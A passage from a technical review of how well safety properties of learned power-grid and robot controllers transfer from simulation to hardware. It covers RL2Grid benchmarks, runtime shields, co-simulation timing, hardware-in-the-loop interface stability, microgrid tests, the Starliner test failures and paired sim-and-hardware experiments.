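|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, random line outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, planned maintenance only | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, random line outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The other two algorithms that Marchesini and colleagues tried on these tasks scored at most 0.29 (about eight days) on the larger grids. Controllers that instead redispatched generators scored at most 0.25 on any grid. These are standard algorithms trained for at most 48 hours, so better methods may score much higher.

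Even the score of 0.99 would be poor for a real grid. Each collapse can account for at most one lost month, so an average loss of 1% means that at least one month in 100 ended in collapse, or about one collapse every eight years. If the average collapse loses half a month, there is one about every four years. The policy also chose from only 50 actions, which the researchers had selected by running the available actions in the same simulator used for the test and keeping those under which the grid survived longest.

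Survival does not measure how often lines are overloaded. RL2Grid disconnects a line only after more than two consecutive overloaded steps, so a line could be moderately overloaded in two of every three steps for a month without ending the episode. Marchesini and colleagues therefore define two costs. The first counts failures to meet demand and separations of the grid, and the second counts, at every step, overloaded lines and lines disconnected by overload. They then train a version of PPO that adds a penalty for each cost and increases that penalty while the cost is above its threshold.

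On the 14-substation grid, this version failed to control the grid and often exceeded the thresholds. Its overloads were more severe than those of the unconstrained controllers, probably because the penalties made the task too hard to learn. The paper plots the costs but gives no figures. Its main text sets the threshold for unmet demand and separation at zero, while the appendix sets it at 50 and the overload threshold at zero. A threshold of 50 would allow every policy, because the first unmet demand or separation ends the episode and adds at most 2 to the cost. The appendix has probably swapped the two numbers.

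The discount factor is another weakness. Marchesini and colleagues set it to 0.9 per five-minute step, so a violation four hours ahead counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one. Switching earlier in the day could therefore lead to an overload at the evening peak with almost no effect on the training objective.

*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark, divides the grid among several cooperating controllers. The trained controllers were tested on two years of data for the 14-substation grid. The best unconstrained method survived for 79% of an episode on average, compared with 18% for a controller that never acts. Average survival was 19% with a constraint on unmet demand and separation, and 4% with a constraint on overloads.

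The researchers call the constraint satisfaction of these methods promising, but a low overload cost can be misleading because the cost is summed over the episode, which ends when the grid collapses. A controller that survives 4% of a 28-day episode has little more than a day to accumulate overloads. Dividing the cost by the number of steps survived would remove this advantage.

### A shield that uses the test simulator

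Engineers can check each action before it takes effect instead of training a policy to respect limits. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) places such a check, called a shield, between a policy and a power grid simulated in Grid2Op. The policy can do nothing or disconnect one line. The shield simulates the proposed action one step ahead and replaces it with no action if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. In the hierarchical version, a high-level policy proposes topology goals and a lower layer carries them out.

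Malik trained the policies on the 14-substation grid. One test forced a line outage on that grid, and another ran the policies, without retraining, on a larger grid with 59 lines. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. Peak loading is the highest loading of any line in an episode, averaged over episodes. A loading of 1 is the limit.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
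|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, normal | Policy alone | 164 | 0.92 | not given |
| | Policy with shield | 188 | 0.89 | not given |
| 14 substations, line outage | Policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 59-line grid | Policy alone | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchy alone | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
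| | Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After a line outage, the shield tripled the ordinary policy's survival, but an average peak loading of 1.14 contradicts Malik's description of safety as "a runtime invariant". The shield can reject an action, but it cannot guarantee that a safe one exists. Once an outage has overloaded a line, even doing nothing may be unsafe. Because the shield looks only one step ahead, it also misses failures that take longer to develop, including those that become unavoidable before they happen.

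The hierarchical controller stayed within the limit on average, but the shield intervened only once in every four episodes, so the controller's policy probably accounts for most of the improvement. Malik gives no result for the hierarchy alone after an outage, and that result would have settled the question. On the larger grid every controller survived all 200 steps, and the ordinary policy without a shield had nearly the same peak loading as the full system.

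In all these experiments, the shield predicts the effect of an action with the same network equations, line parameters and limits that the simulator then uses to simulate it. The shield would not have this advantage on a real grid. Malik acknowledges that a real deployment would need a fast and reliable substitute model. If that model predicted a loading of 97% on a line whose true loading was 5% higher, the shield would approve an action that put the line at 102%.

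Researchers could measure this effect without hardware. According to the Grid2Op documentation, the model a controller uses for forecasts can differ from the simulated grid. Researchers could therefore give the shield slightly wrong line parameters and count the overloads caused by actions it approves, which would show how accurate its model has to be.

### What steady-state simulators leave out

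A power-flow solver computes the steady state the grid settles into but does not model the transient before it. *Learning to Operate Distribution Grids with Extreme Penetration of Renewables* (Shi, 2023) gives response times of seconds or longer for conventional generators and milliseconds or less for power electronics. A disturbance can therefore begin and end, or black out the grid, between two of Grid2Op's five-minute steps.

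Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark omits fast transients and the detailed behaviour of inverters and protection. Grid2Op does imitate the relays that disconnect overloaded lines, but its documentation describes protection against abnormal voltage as a future addition. Several safety properties are therefore beyond the reach of such a simulator, however many episodes it runs:

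| Safety property | Why a steady-state simulator cannot test it |
|---|---|
| Frequency stays within limits after a power station fails | The solver assumes that generation and demand balance at every step |
| Voltage recovers within a second of a short circuit | No values exist between one settled state and the next |
| No inverter disconnects during a voltage dip | The model contains no such protection |
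| Oscillations die out | The solver finds an equilibrium without checking that it is stable |
| Commands arrive in time to help | Actions take effect without a communication delay |

These omissions matter because protection that grid models left out has contributed to real blackouts. Steady-state simulation is better suited to sustained line overloads, because a line takes minutes to heat up. Grid2Op can also use a more detailed solver that tracks voltages over time, but the studies described here did not use one.

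### Co-simulation and the exchange interval

Co-simulation can add some of the missing behaviour, such as communication delays. Frameworks such as HELICS, developed by US national laboratories, and mosaik connect the simulation programs and keep their clocks aligned. This is difficult because a power simulation usually runs continuously, while a network simulation jumps from one event to the next at irregular intervals (Nguyen, Besanger and colleagues, 2017, *Using Power-Hardware-in-the-Loop Experiments together with Co-simulation*).

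The simplest solution is to let each simulator run independently and pause at fixed times to exchange values. The length of the interval can then decide whether the system appears stable. Suppose a controller corrects a voltage error $e$ at a rate of 15 times the error per second, and the voltage simply accumulates these corrections, which makes it what control engineers call an integrator. If one program solves the whole loop continuously, the error shrinks smoothly towards zero. In a co-simulation, the controller sees the voltage only at each exchange and holds its correction until the next one, $h$ seconds later. The error then changes by $-15h$ times its last value:

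$$e_{n+1}=(1-15h)\,e_n$$

With an exchange every 0.1 seconds, each exchange multiplies the error by −0.5. An error of 1 volt becomes −0.5 volts, then 0.25, and is about 0.001 volts after one second. With an exchange every 0.2 seconds, the factor is −2, so the same error becomes −2 volts, then 4, and reaches −32 volts after one second. The error shrinks only if the interval between exchanges is below 2/15 of a second, or about 0.13 seconds.

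If the real controller updates every 0.2 seconds, a co-simulation that exchanges values every 0.1 seconds misses a dangerous instability. If the real controller updates every 0.1 seconds and the simulators exchange values every 0.2 seconds, the test shows an instability that the equipment does not have. Grid2Op would show neither instability, because the whole process takes place within one of its time steps.

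Delay has a similar effect. If both simulators run an interval in parallel and exchange values afterwards, each works with the other's previous result, and the error follows

$$e_{n+1}=e_n-15h\,e_{n-1}$$

When the interval between exchanges is 0.1 seconds, the previously stable loop oscillates, and the oscillations grow by about 22% per exchange. The loop is stable only if the interval is below 1/15 of a second, about 0.07 seconds. A real network that delivers each measurement one interval late would cause the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues warn that laboratory networks have unrealistically short delays because the devices are close together, and that long distances can cause faulty control behaviour.

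Engineers should therefore set the controller's update period separately from the exchange interval. The update period should match the actual device. They can then shorten the exchange interval until the results stop changing. This removes the error due to the coupling, but it does not check whether the assumed update period and delays are correct.

Fixed exchange times also delay the response to sudden events. With an interval of 0.1 seconds, data about a short circuit just after an exchange reaches the other simulator almost 0.1 seconds late, which could change whether a relay operates in time. The alternative is to process all events in order from a single list. Nguyen and colleagues note that this is slower, because only one simulator can run at a time.

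### Controllers that left the simulator

Grid Mind was the start of the best-known attempt to bring a learned grid controller into a control room. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained it to choose generator voltages and tested it on tens of thousands of simulated scenarios on a standard 14-bus network, as described in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A re-examination, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020), found that the controller had learned just two sets of voltage settings that worked in every scenario. The number of scenarios was therefore weak evidence that the controller could adapt to conditions that needed a different response.

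*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype deployed in the control centre of the Jiangsu branch of State Grid, the Chinese utility, and designed to regulate voltage and reduce transmission losses without overloading lines. Shi's slides give results from November 2019 for what appears to be the same pilot, although they do not name the utility. The pilot covered 96 transmission lines and a maximum load of 3,500 megawatts. Every five minutes, the control-centre software supplied a snapshot of the grid, the controller proposed new settings within milliseconds, and a power-flow calculation checked them.

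The training and execution periods included 810 snapshots with violations. The check found that the controller's settings removed every violation and overloaded no line. Average losses fell by 3.5% in the training period and 3.9% in the execution period. The starting conditions were real, unlike Grid2Op's synthetic time series, but a power-flow model predicted the outcomes. Shi presents no voltages metered before and after an action, so there are no data on violations on the physical grid. The 810 successes also represent far fewer than 810 independent tests, because grid conditions change little in five minutes.

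Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes a more recent project that did measure the response of real equipment. The engineers developed an AI-driven controller in simulation to coordinate inverters and batteries, tested it with real inverters in a laboratory, and then took it to two sites in Lubbock, Texas. They ran it for one whole day and left it off for another. Voltage at the site is typically about 5% above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the target.

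Sandia National Laboratories published no count of limit violations for either day. A count would have been informative because the usual range ends at 5% above normal, and small changes near that point determine whether the voltage exceeds the limit. A two-day comparison also cannot separate the controller's effect from differences in weather and demand. Switching the controller on and off at random over several weeks would make the comparison much stronger.

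*MARL2GRID-TR*, by researchers at RTE and their partners, contains no field data and treats deployment as a future step. It proposes offline simulation first, then shadow mode, in which a controller receives live data but its decisions do not reach the equipment. Shadow mode would expose the controller to real sensor errors, missing data and unusual conditions. But the grid would not respond to the controller's decisions, so engineers would still need a model to predict whether those decisions would have been safe.

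## Hardware-in-the-loop tests

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a controller's commands take effect, unlike in shadow mode, but the grid they act on is at least partly simulated. A real-time simulator calculates voltages and currents in fixed steps, often of about 50 microseconds, and must finish each step before the next is due.

In controller HIL, the real device is a controller, and all the power equipment is simulated. The controller and the simulator exchange only low-voltage signals or network messages. In power HIL, the real device, such as an inverter, consumes or produces power. An amplifier applies the voltage calculated by the simulator to the device, and sensors send the resulting current measurements back to the simulator.

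Brandl and colleagues used both forms to test a controller that restarts a microgrid (a small grid that can run on its own) after a blackout. They first connected an industrial control computer to a simulated microgrid. They then had the same computer command a real battery inverter while the rest of the microgrid remained simulated.

| Part of the system | Controller HIL | Power HIL |
|---|---|---|
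| Control code, processor and ports | Real | Real for the controls inside the device |
| Protection built into an inverter | Real only if it runs on the connected controller | Real |
| Switching, heating and physical limits of the inverter | Simulated | Real |
| Long-distance communication | Simulated or absent | Simulated or absent |
| Lines, loads and other plants | Simulated | Simulated |

### Running the final code in real time

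Controller HIL can reveal faults that arise when engineers turn a working algorithm into a product. *Analyzing Standardization Needs for CHIL-based Testing of Power Systems and Components* (Lauss, Pröstl Andrén and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that regulates voltage in a distribution network by changing a transformer's tap position and adjusting the reactive power of local generators. The algorithm passed its offline tests, and engineers then rewrote it in another programming language for use in operation. When they ran the new program against a real-time network simulation, many new problems appeared.

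The researchers also ran the controller with and without a 60-second interruption in communication. An overvoltage that lasted about 12 seconds without the interruption lasted about 50 seconds with it. If the safety property were "no overvoltage lasts longer than 30 seconds", the same code on the same simulated network would satisfy it in one run and violate it in the other. The researchers had to choose the length of the interruption, so the test cannot show how long interruptions last in the field.

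Lauss and colleagues use the term "controller HIL" for a setup in which a program exchanges data with a simulator, but they mention no dedicated control device. Such a test can find software faults and the effects of delay, but it cannot reveal that the processor in the substation is too slow.

In another test by Lauss and colleagues, a solar inverter's controls respond to a sudden voltage dip while a simulator represents the inverter's circuits in one-microsecond steps. They report very high accuracy compared with laboratory tests of physical inverters at rated power, but give no error figures. Even a precise match at rated power would not show how well the simulated circuits represent an inverter at low power, or one connected to a real grid.

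### The ideal transformer method

Power HIL removes the need for a model of the inverter but introduces a new source of error, the interface between the simulated grid and the device. The simplest interface is the ideal transformer method, which usually works as follows:

1. The simulator calculates the voltage at the point where the device connects.
2. The amplifier applies this voltage to the device.
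3. A sensor measures the current that the device draws.
4. The simulator uses this current to calculate the next voltage.

In a real circuit made only of resistors, voltage and current settle almost instantly. On the rig, the simulator always works with a slightly old current. Suppose the simulated source has voltage $V_S$ and resistance $R_S$, and the device has resistance $R_D$. If $i_n$ is the current after pass $n$, the next current is

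$$i_{n+1}=\frac{V_S-R_S\,i_n}{R_D}$$

The real circuit would carry a current of $i^*=V_S/(R_S+R_D)$. Subtracting this from both sides gives the error after each pass:

$$i_{n+1}-i^*=-\frac{R_S}{R_D}\,(i_n-i^*)$$

Each pass reverses the error's sign and multiplies its size by $R_S/R_D$. The rig is therefore stable only if the simulated source resistance is lower than the device's resistance. The table shows the results for a constant 120-volt source, a source resistance of 1 ohm and an initial current of zero.

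| Pass | 2-ohm device | 0.5-ohm device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 V, 60 A | 120 V, 240 A |
| 2 | 60 V, 30 A | −120 V, −240 A |
| 3 | 90 V, 45 A | 360 V, 720 A |
| 4 | 75 V, 37.5 A | −600 V, −1,200 A |
| Real circuit | 80 V, 40 A | 40 V, 80 A |

The real circuit is stable with either device. On the rig, the values approach the correct ones with the 2-ohm device, but the 0.5-ohm device would soon drive the amplifier to its limits or make it shut down. An engineer who didn't know that the rig can cause this instability might blame the device.

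The error with the 0.5-ohm device doubles on every pass, so shortening the delay only makes it grow faster. Engineers can instead reverse the roles, so that the amplifier imposes the simulated current and the sensor returns the voltage. Each pass then multiplies the error by $R_D/R_S$, which is 0.5 for the 0.5-ohm device but 2 for the 2-ohm device. Neither version works for a device whose resistance crosses 1 ohm during the test.

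Real grids also have inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current. If the interface passes all frequencies equally, the test is stable only if the simulated inductance does not exceed the device's. An electric heater has almost no inductance, so connecting one to a realistic simulated grid through such an interface would be unstable whatever their resistances. These tests can still work because real amplifiers respond only weakly to very fast changes.

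### Trading accuracy for stability

Resch, Friedrich and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Analysis of Power Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulations for Grid Applications*, measured these limits with a 28.6-ohm resistive load. They raised the simulated source resistance until the voltage and current became distorted, then compared the result with a calculation and an offline simulation of the rig. The total delay was 590 microseconds with a switching amplifier, which is efficient but slow, and about 125 microseconds with a linear amplifier, which is faster but wastes more energy. In some tests, a filter removed fast changes from the measured current before the simulator used it.

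The table gives the highest stable ratio of source resistance to device resistance.

| Amplifier and filter | Calculated | Simulated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, no added filter | 1.6 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Switching, 159 Hz filter | 2.1 | 2.4 | about 2.6 |
| Switching, 80 Hz filter | 3.3 | 3.6 | about 4.4 |
| Linear, no added filter | 1.01 | not given | never stable |
| Linear, 159 Hz filter | 13.1 | 14.2 | 9.1 |

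Resch and colleagues label the filters 1 kHz and 0.5 kHz, but the limits they calculated match filters of 1,000 and 500 radians per second, or about 159 and 80 Hz. The delay they give for the 1 kHz filter in a later test also matches 159 Hz. The filters therefore remove much more of the signal than filters at the labeled frequencies would.

The rig also has a sim-to-real gap. With the switching amplifier, the calculated stability limit was slightly too low. With the linear amplifier and a filter, it was more than 40% too high, and without a filter, noise in the measured current caused oscillations that the calculation did not predict. *Operational Range of Several Interface Algorithms for Different Power Hardware-In-The-Loop Setups* (2017) also recommends testing the stable range of the physical rig, because wiring, electromagnetic interference and extra delays are difficult to simulate.

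Filtering extends the stable range but changes the current that the simulated grid receives. A 159 Hz filter passes 95% of the current at the grid frequency of 50 Hz, but only 54% at 250 Hz, where inverters often produce distortion. It also delays the 50 Hz current by nearly a millisecond. The rig's own delay brings the total to about 1.56 milliseconds, or 28 degrees of a cycle. A heater draws no reactive power, so its true power factor (the share of voltage times current that does useful work) is 1, but in the simulation it would appear to be 0.88. Even without the filter, Resch and colleagues measured a power factor of 0.986. This matters for a test of voltage control because the false reactive power changes the simulated voltage.

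A stable rig can also give completely wrong results. Resch and colleagues increased the delay until the current was half a cycle late, and their resistive circuit remained stable. A half-cycle shift reverses the current's sign, so a heater consuming power appears in the simulated grid as a generator supplying it.

Filtering can also hide a real instability. Suppose an inverter and a real grid double a 500 Hz oscillation each time it travels around the loop between them. A 159 Hz filter on the rig passes only 30% of the current at that frequency, so each trip multiplies the oscillation by 0.6 instead of 2. The oscillation would grow in the field but die out on the rig. This is the opposite of the error with the 0.5-ohm device, where the rig is unstable and the real circuit is stable.

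In *Power Hardware-In-the-Loop Testing of a Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading Framework*, Perrau, Stojkovic and Verbič (2022) connected commercial equipment (a solar inverter, a battery inverter and a variable load) to a simulated street where households sold electricity to one another. The rig was unstable, which they attributed largely to distorted currents from the inverters. They stabilised it by converting the measured voltage and current into active and reactive power before passing them to the simulated street. This kept the distortion out of the simulation, so the test could show whether the battery followed its power commands, but not how distorted currents would affect the neighbours.

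The physical equipment still revealed problems that an idealised model could have missed. The household sometimes delivered more or less power than it had traded. Two standard ways of calculating power also gave considerably different readings, because one assumes an undistorted current.

Other interfaces add components to the circuit. The damping impedance method adds an estimate of the device's impedance, its combined resistance and inductance, to the simulation. If the estimate is exact, the error does not build up. In the simplest form of the method, an estimate of 0.6 ohms for the 0.5-ohm device would reduce the factor from 2 to about 0.13. But Resch and colleagues point out that an exact estimate requires a perfect model of the device, which would make the hardware test unnecessary.

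In the laboratory tests in *Operational Range of Several Interface Algorithms*, the ideal transformer method was stable only for ratios below 1.5, while the damping impedance method remained stable throughout. However, the usual version of the damping impedance method needs an additional physical component between the amplifier and the device. In these tests it was a 104.9-ohm resistor, about twice the 53-ohm load in the first test, and a component that large considerably affects the results.

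### Matching the direct connection

*Power Hardware-in-the-loop Interfacing via H∞ Model Matching* (Eid, Meagher and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accuracy from transparency. An interface is accurate if the voltage and current in the simulation settle to the same values as at the device. It is transparent if those values are also the ones that a direct connection would produce.

Suppose a test rig has a 1-ohm source and a 2-ohm device, and engineers stabilise it by adding 1 ohm of resistance to the circuit. The simulation and the hardware could then agree on 30 amperes, with 60 volts across the device. The interface would be accurate because the two sides agree, but it wouldn't be transparent, because a direct connection would give 40 amperes and 80 volts. A safety test needs a transparent interface because the device is connected directly once deployed.

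Eid and colleagues design for transparency by modelling the direct connection and then searching for an interface that reproduces it. They use H-infinity control, a method that minimises the largest amplification from an input to an error across all frequencies. The input is the grid voltage, and the errors are how far the rig's voltages and currents differ from those of the direct connection. The calculation also includes the amplifier and the delays, and penalises excessive commands.

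Tests of a new interface used electric heaters, 24 ohms per phase, on simulated grids of different strengths. The short-circuit ratio measures a grid's strength relative to the connected device. For a heater, a ratio of 2 means that the source impedance is roughly half the heater's, and a ratio of 0.1 means that it is roughly ten times the heater's. The ideal transformer method performed acceptably at ratios of 5 and above, deteriorated sharply at 2 and was unstable at 1. The new interface remained stable, with acceptable accuracy, at all five ratios tested, from 0.1 to 200.

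The wider stable range is promising for tests on weak grids, but Eid and colleagues say they cannot formally attribute it to their method, because they did not consider robustness when designing it. They also followed the field's convention of measuring accuracy rather than transparency itself. For heaters, they could have compared the results with the voltages and currents of a direct connection, which are easy to calculate.

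Inverters will be a harder test of the method, which needs a model of the device. A heater is close to a plain resistor, but an inverter's response depends on its software and operating mode, which is often the reason for testing the hardware.

### Testing the Borrego Springs microgrid

*Power-Hardware-in-the-Loop Experiments of a Microgrid* (Pratt, Prabakar and Symko-Davies, 2025) reports tests of equipment for a working microgrid in Borrego Springs, California. The utility, San Diego Gas & Electric, wanted a 1-megawatt battery to set the voltage and frequency when the microgrid disconnects from the main grid, a job diesel generators used to do.

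The rig included the same microgrid controller that the utility uses in the field and a real inverter with the same manufacturer, product line and controls as the one at the site. The inverter was rated at only 88 kilowatts, so the researchers multiplied its current by 11.36 in the simulation to represent the full-sized battery. The simulator modelled the power lines, loads, rooftop solar panels and other storage systems.

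They measured how accurately the rig transferred active power from the inverter to the simulation:

| Inverter output, share of rating | Power from the inverter | Power in the simulation, before scaling up | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7.1 kW | 4.8 kW | 33% |
| 17% | 14.7 kW | 13.4 kW | 9% |
| 25% | 22.4 kW | 21.9 kW | 2% |
| 35% | 30.4 kW | 30.1 kW | 1% |
| 54% | 47.4 kW | 46.2 kW | 3% |

The rig, like a simulator, therefore has a validation domain. Results with the inverter at 8% of its rating deserve much less trust than results at 35%, and the table has no data for outputs above 54%. Pratt and colleagues also measured these errors in steady state, with a simpler model of the microgrid. For changing output, they show a single comparison and describe the accuracy as good.

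In the main test, the microgrid disconnected from the main grid while the battery was supplying 340 kilowatts, about a third of its rating and a level at which the steady-state error was small. Frequency fell from 60 to 59.89 Hz and settled at 59.98 Hz. In another test, the load rose suddenly by 200 kilowatts. Frequency fell to 59.58 Hz but was back above 59.94 Hz within 75 milliseconds.

The tests also show how a simulated component can limit a conclusion about real hardware. The microgrid has a bank of ultracapacitors, which store small amounts of energy and can release it quickly. The researchers expected the simulated bank to supply about 20 kilowatts after the disconnection, but it did not visibly respond. The frequency dip lasted less than 100 milliseconds, and the model needed 190 milliseconds to reach full power after a large drop in frequency. It had needed 280 milliseconds before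 the researchers changed how it measures frequency. The test therefore supports a conclusion about how the real inverter handles the disconnection without help from the ultracapacitors. It does not show whether the ultracapacitors at Borrego Springs would help, because that depends on how fast the physical bank responds, and the rig did not include it.

Field tests were the utility's next step, so these results do not compare the rig with the microgrid itself. With recordings from those tests, engineers could reproduce the load, solar output and switch timing on the rig, then compare the frequency dip and each unit's power with the field measurements. The rig's 1% error in power measures only how well the interface works. The error in the predicted frequency dip would also include mistakes in the grid model and in scaling up the smaller inverter.

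### A HIL study with no device under test

"Hardware-in-the-loop" can also describe a test in which the only hardware is the simulator and its data connections. In *SafePowerGraph-HIL*, Ma, Ghamizi and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict the voltage at each bus (connection point) in a standard test grid and the power from the generator that balances supply and demand. The grid has nine buses, three generators and three loads.

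The researchers first trained the network on data from pandapower, an ordinary power-flow program, then modelled the same grid on a real-time simulator. The simulator sent its measurements to a cloud database through SCADA, software that utilities use to monitor and control equipment. The loads changed every two and a half minutes, and the researchers collected 500 sets of data for further training. They describe no physical inverter, relay or grid controller in the set-up.

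| Training and test data | Error for bus voltages | Error for the balancing generator |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on pandapower | 0.00062 | 0.00029 |
| Trained on pandapower, tested on the real-time simulator | 2.058 | 0.043 |
| Further training on the real-time simulator, then tested on it | 1.789 | 0.011 |

Further training reduced the errors by 13% and 75%. Ma and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the method helps bridge the gap between simulation and real-world conditions. But the additional training data and the test data came from the same real-time simulator, and the experiment included no measurements from a power grid, so it measures transfer from one simulator to another.

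The error remaining after the additional training is also very large. For bus voltages, it was almost 2,900 times the error on pandapower data. Ma and colleagues do not specify how they normalised these figures. If they divided the squared error by the variance of the data, a network that always predicted the average would score 1, a lower error than 1.789. Two programs that model the same small grid in a steady state should largely agree, so the cause may be a mismatch in parameters or conventions, such as the reference point for voltage angles. Engineers should look for such a mismatch before training a network to compensate for it.

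The experiment tests a predictor, not a controller, so it doesn't show whether any action would be safe. The paper does cite Amir and colleagues, who used HIL simulation to test a learned controller for electric vehicle charging. Sandia's engineers also tested their AI-driven voltage controller with real inverters before the trial in Lubbock. A useful next experiment would be to train a controller entirely in one simulator, then connect it to a power HIL rig and count violations without further training. Training it on the rig as well could teach it to correct reactive power that exists only because of the rig's delay.

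### Starliner and the faults between tests

Testing each part on a good rig can still miss faults in how the parts work together. In December 2019, Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, failed to reach the station on its first orbital flight, which carried no crew.

NASA published an account of the joint investigation in March 2020. After separating from its rocket, Starliner was supposed to perform manoeuvres at times set by an onboard clock. A coding error made the capsule copy the time from the rocket before the rocket had set the correct time for launch. The clock was wrong by 11 hours, according to Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems*. The capsule therefore acted as if it were at a different point in the mission and did not perform the correct manoeuvres.

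Boeing had divided its tests into short segments instead of simulating the whole sequence from launch to docking, as Engadget also reports. Such an error could survive this testing because a test that begins after separation, with the clock already set correctly, cannot reveal that the capsule sets it incorrectly. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) confirms that nobody ran an end-to-end test before the flight.

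After the clock error, engineers reviewed the rest of the software while Starliner was in orbit and found a second fault. It affected the separation of the crew capsule from the service module, the section that carries the main engines. They corrected it before the separation. Boeing had tested this software with an emulator, which imitates the hardware, instead of the service module itself. Engadget reports that the emulator was flawed and that the fault could have destroyed the vehicle.

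The investigators' final list contained 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation. They called for an end-to-end test, using as much flight hardware as possible, before every flight. NASA also asked for emulators "similar enough to the actual flight system to adequately uncover issues". In 2020, though, NASA's safety panel found that no single facility could test all the electronics and software together, according to R&D World.

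Grid tests can have the same weakness. Suppose one test shows that a microgrid controller opens the switch to the main grid correctly, and another, which starts with the switch already open, shows that the battery keeps frequency stable. Both tests could pass even if the controller is two seconds late in telling the battery to take over. Only a test that includes both devices and runs through the disconnection would reveal the fault.

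### What a passed test supports

Passing a controller HIL test supports a claim such as "this version of the software, on this device, kept voltage within its limits in these 200 scenarios on this grid model, with communication delays of up to five seconds". A power HIL test can also support the claim that a particular inverter responded as required, within the measured error of the rig. A software update or a different inverter requires new evidence. Pratt and colleagues used an inverter from the same product line as the one in the field because performance varies greatly between products, especially when a microgrid disconnects.

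Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) tests run in real time, so they usually cover few scenarios. If a rig runs for 30 days without a violation, and its scenarios are a representative sample of field conditions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is still about 36 per year. HIL tests are therefore much better at finding faults in code, timing and equipment than at showing that violations are rare.

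The claim also depends on the model of the rest of the grid. If that model omits the protection that disconnects neighbouring solar plants, a voltage dip in the field could be deeper and longer than the one the real inverter survived on the rig.

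## Experiments that run the same controller in simulation and on hardware

A paired experiment runs one controller in a simulator and on the complete physical system, then compares the results. The comparison reflects every error in the simulator, including unknown ones. A proof about model error needs an assumption about how far the plant can differ from the model, and a hardware-in-the-loop test still relies on a model of the rest of the grid. A paired experiment needs neither, which makes it the most direct test of whether a safety property transfers.

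Engineers can compare a policy's average results in simulation and on hardware, or they can compare individual runs that have the same starting position, commands and surroundings. Comparing individual runs is more informative. If 10 of 100 simulated runs and 10 of 100 hardware runs violate a limit, the averages match, but the hardware violations might have occurred in the same ten runs as the simulated ones or in ten different runs.

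### SPiDR on a race car and a robot dog

As and colleagues compared policies on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They trained every policy entirely in simulation. Some used ordinary domain randomisation, and others used SPiDR, which adds a penalty wherever the randomised simulators' predictions differ.

The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles, and a motion-capture system tracked its position. Hitting an obstacle added the car's kinetic energy to the cost, so a hard crash added more than a light touch. Each time step outside the arena added 1. The Go1 had to follow commands for its forward, sideways and turning speeds. Its cost rose by 1 at every step when any joint was in the outermost 25% of its range, because extreme joint positions can make the legs collide.

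On both robots, policies trained with domain randomisation met the cost budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on hardware, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it on hardware. The Go1 result was the same when the researchers replaced the underlying learning algorithm with PPO. The paper reports the costs only in plots. The simulated costs come from evaluations during training, not from replays of the hardware trials, so readers cannot tell which individual runs the simulation mispredicted.

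The paper reports five trials for the car and ten for the Go1, but these are trials per policy. For the Go1, the researchers trained each version of a method from five random seeds and tested each of the five resulting policies ten times, which makes 50 trials per version. All policies received the same command sequences, so the comparison between methods is fair. The car results also average over five seeds, which would make 25 trials if each policy had its own five, but the paper does not state this total.

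As and colleagues also tested RAMU, an earlier method for robust safe reinforcement learning, on the Go1. It followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials, or about 6 in 50, and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed every trial without falling. RAMU trained in a single simulator with default settings, while SPiDR trained in many randomised ones, which makes the comparison less informative. As and colleagues suggest that RAMU might transfer better if combined with domain randomisation, but they did not test this.

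On the car, they tried the simpler remedy of training with a stricter budget. Training with budgets of 7.5 and 0 reduced the cost on hardware but did not bring it within the original budget. The failure at 0 may be due to a weakness in the optimiser, which never found a policy that met that budget even in simulation.

These results concern average cost, so a policy could meet its budget despite a collision in one trial. The Go1's cost also measures time spent near the joint limits, not damage. The trials therefore support the claim that SPiDR kept average cost within budget on these two robots, under the commands and layouts tested.

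### Whether safety and performance degrade together

Most measurements of the sim-to-real gap concern performance. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues built a cheap physical test for learned controllers that sense and act through ordinary devices. The controller plays the video game Breakout, moving a paddle to keep a ball in play and break bricks. In simulation, it receives the game's image directly, and the game pauses until the controller acts.

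The researchers then made the task physical in two stages. In the first stage, a camera filmed the screen while the game still waited for the agent. In the second, which was the full system, the game ran on a separate computer without waiting, and the agent pressed keys through an emulated keyboard that held each key for 116 milliseconds.

The table gives scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human player. Each score averages the middle half of 100 games.

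| Where the agent played | Trained in simulation | Trained on the same set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Camera, with a game that waits | 0.006 | 0.65 |
| Camera and keyboard, with a game that does not wait | 0.021 | 0.49 |

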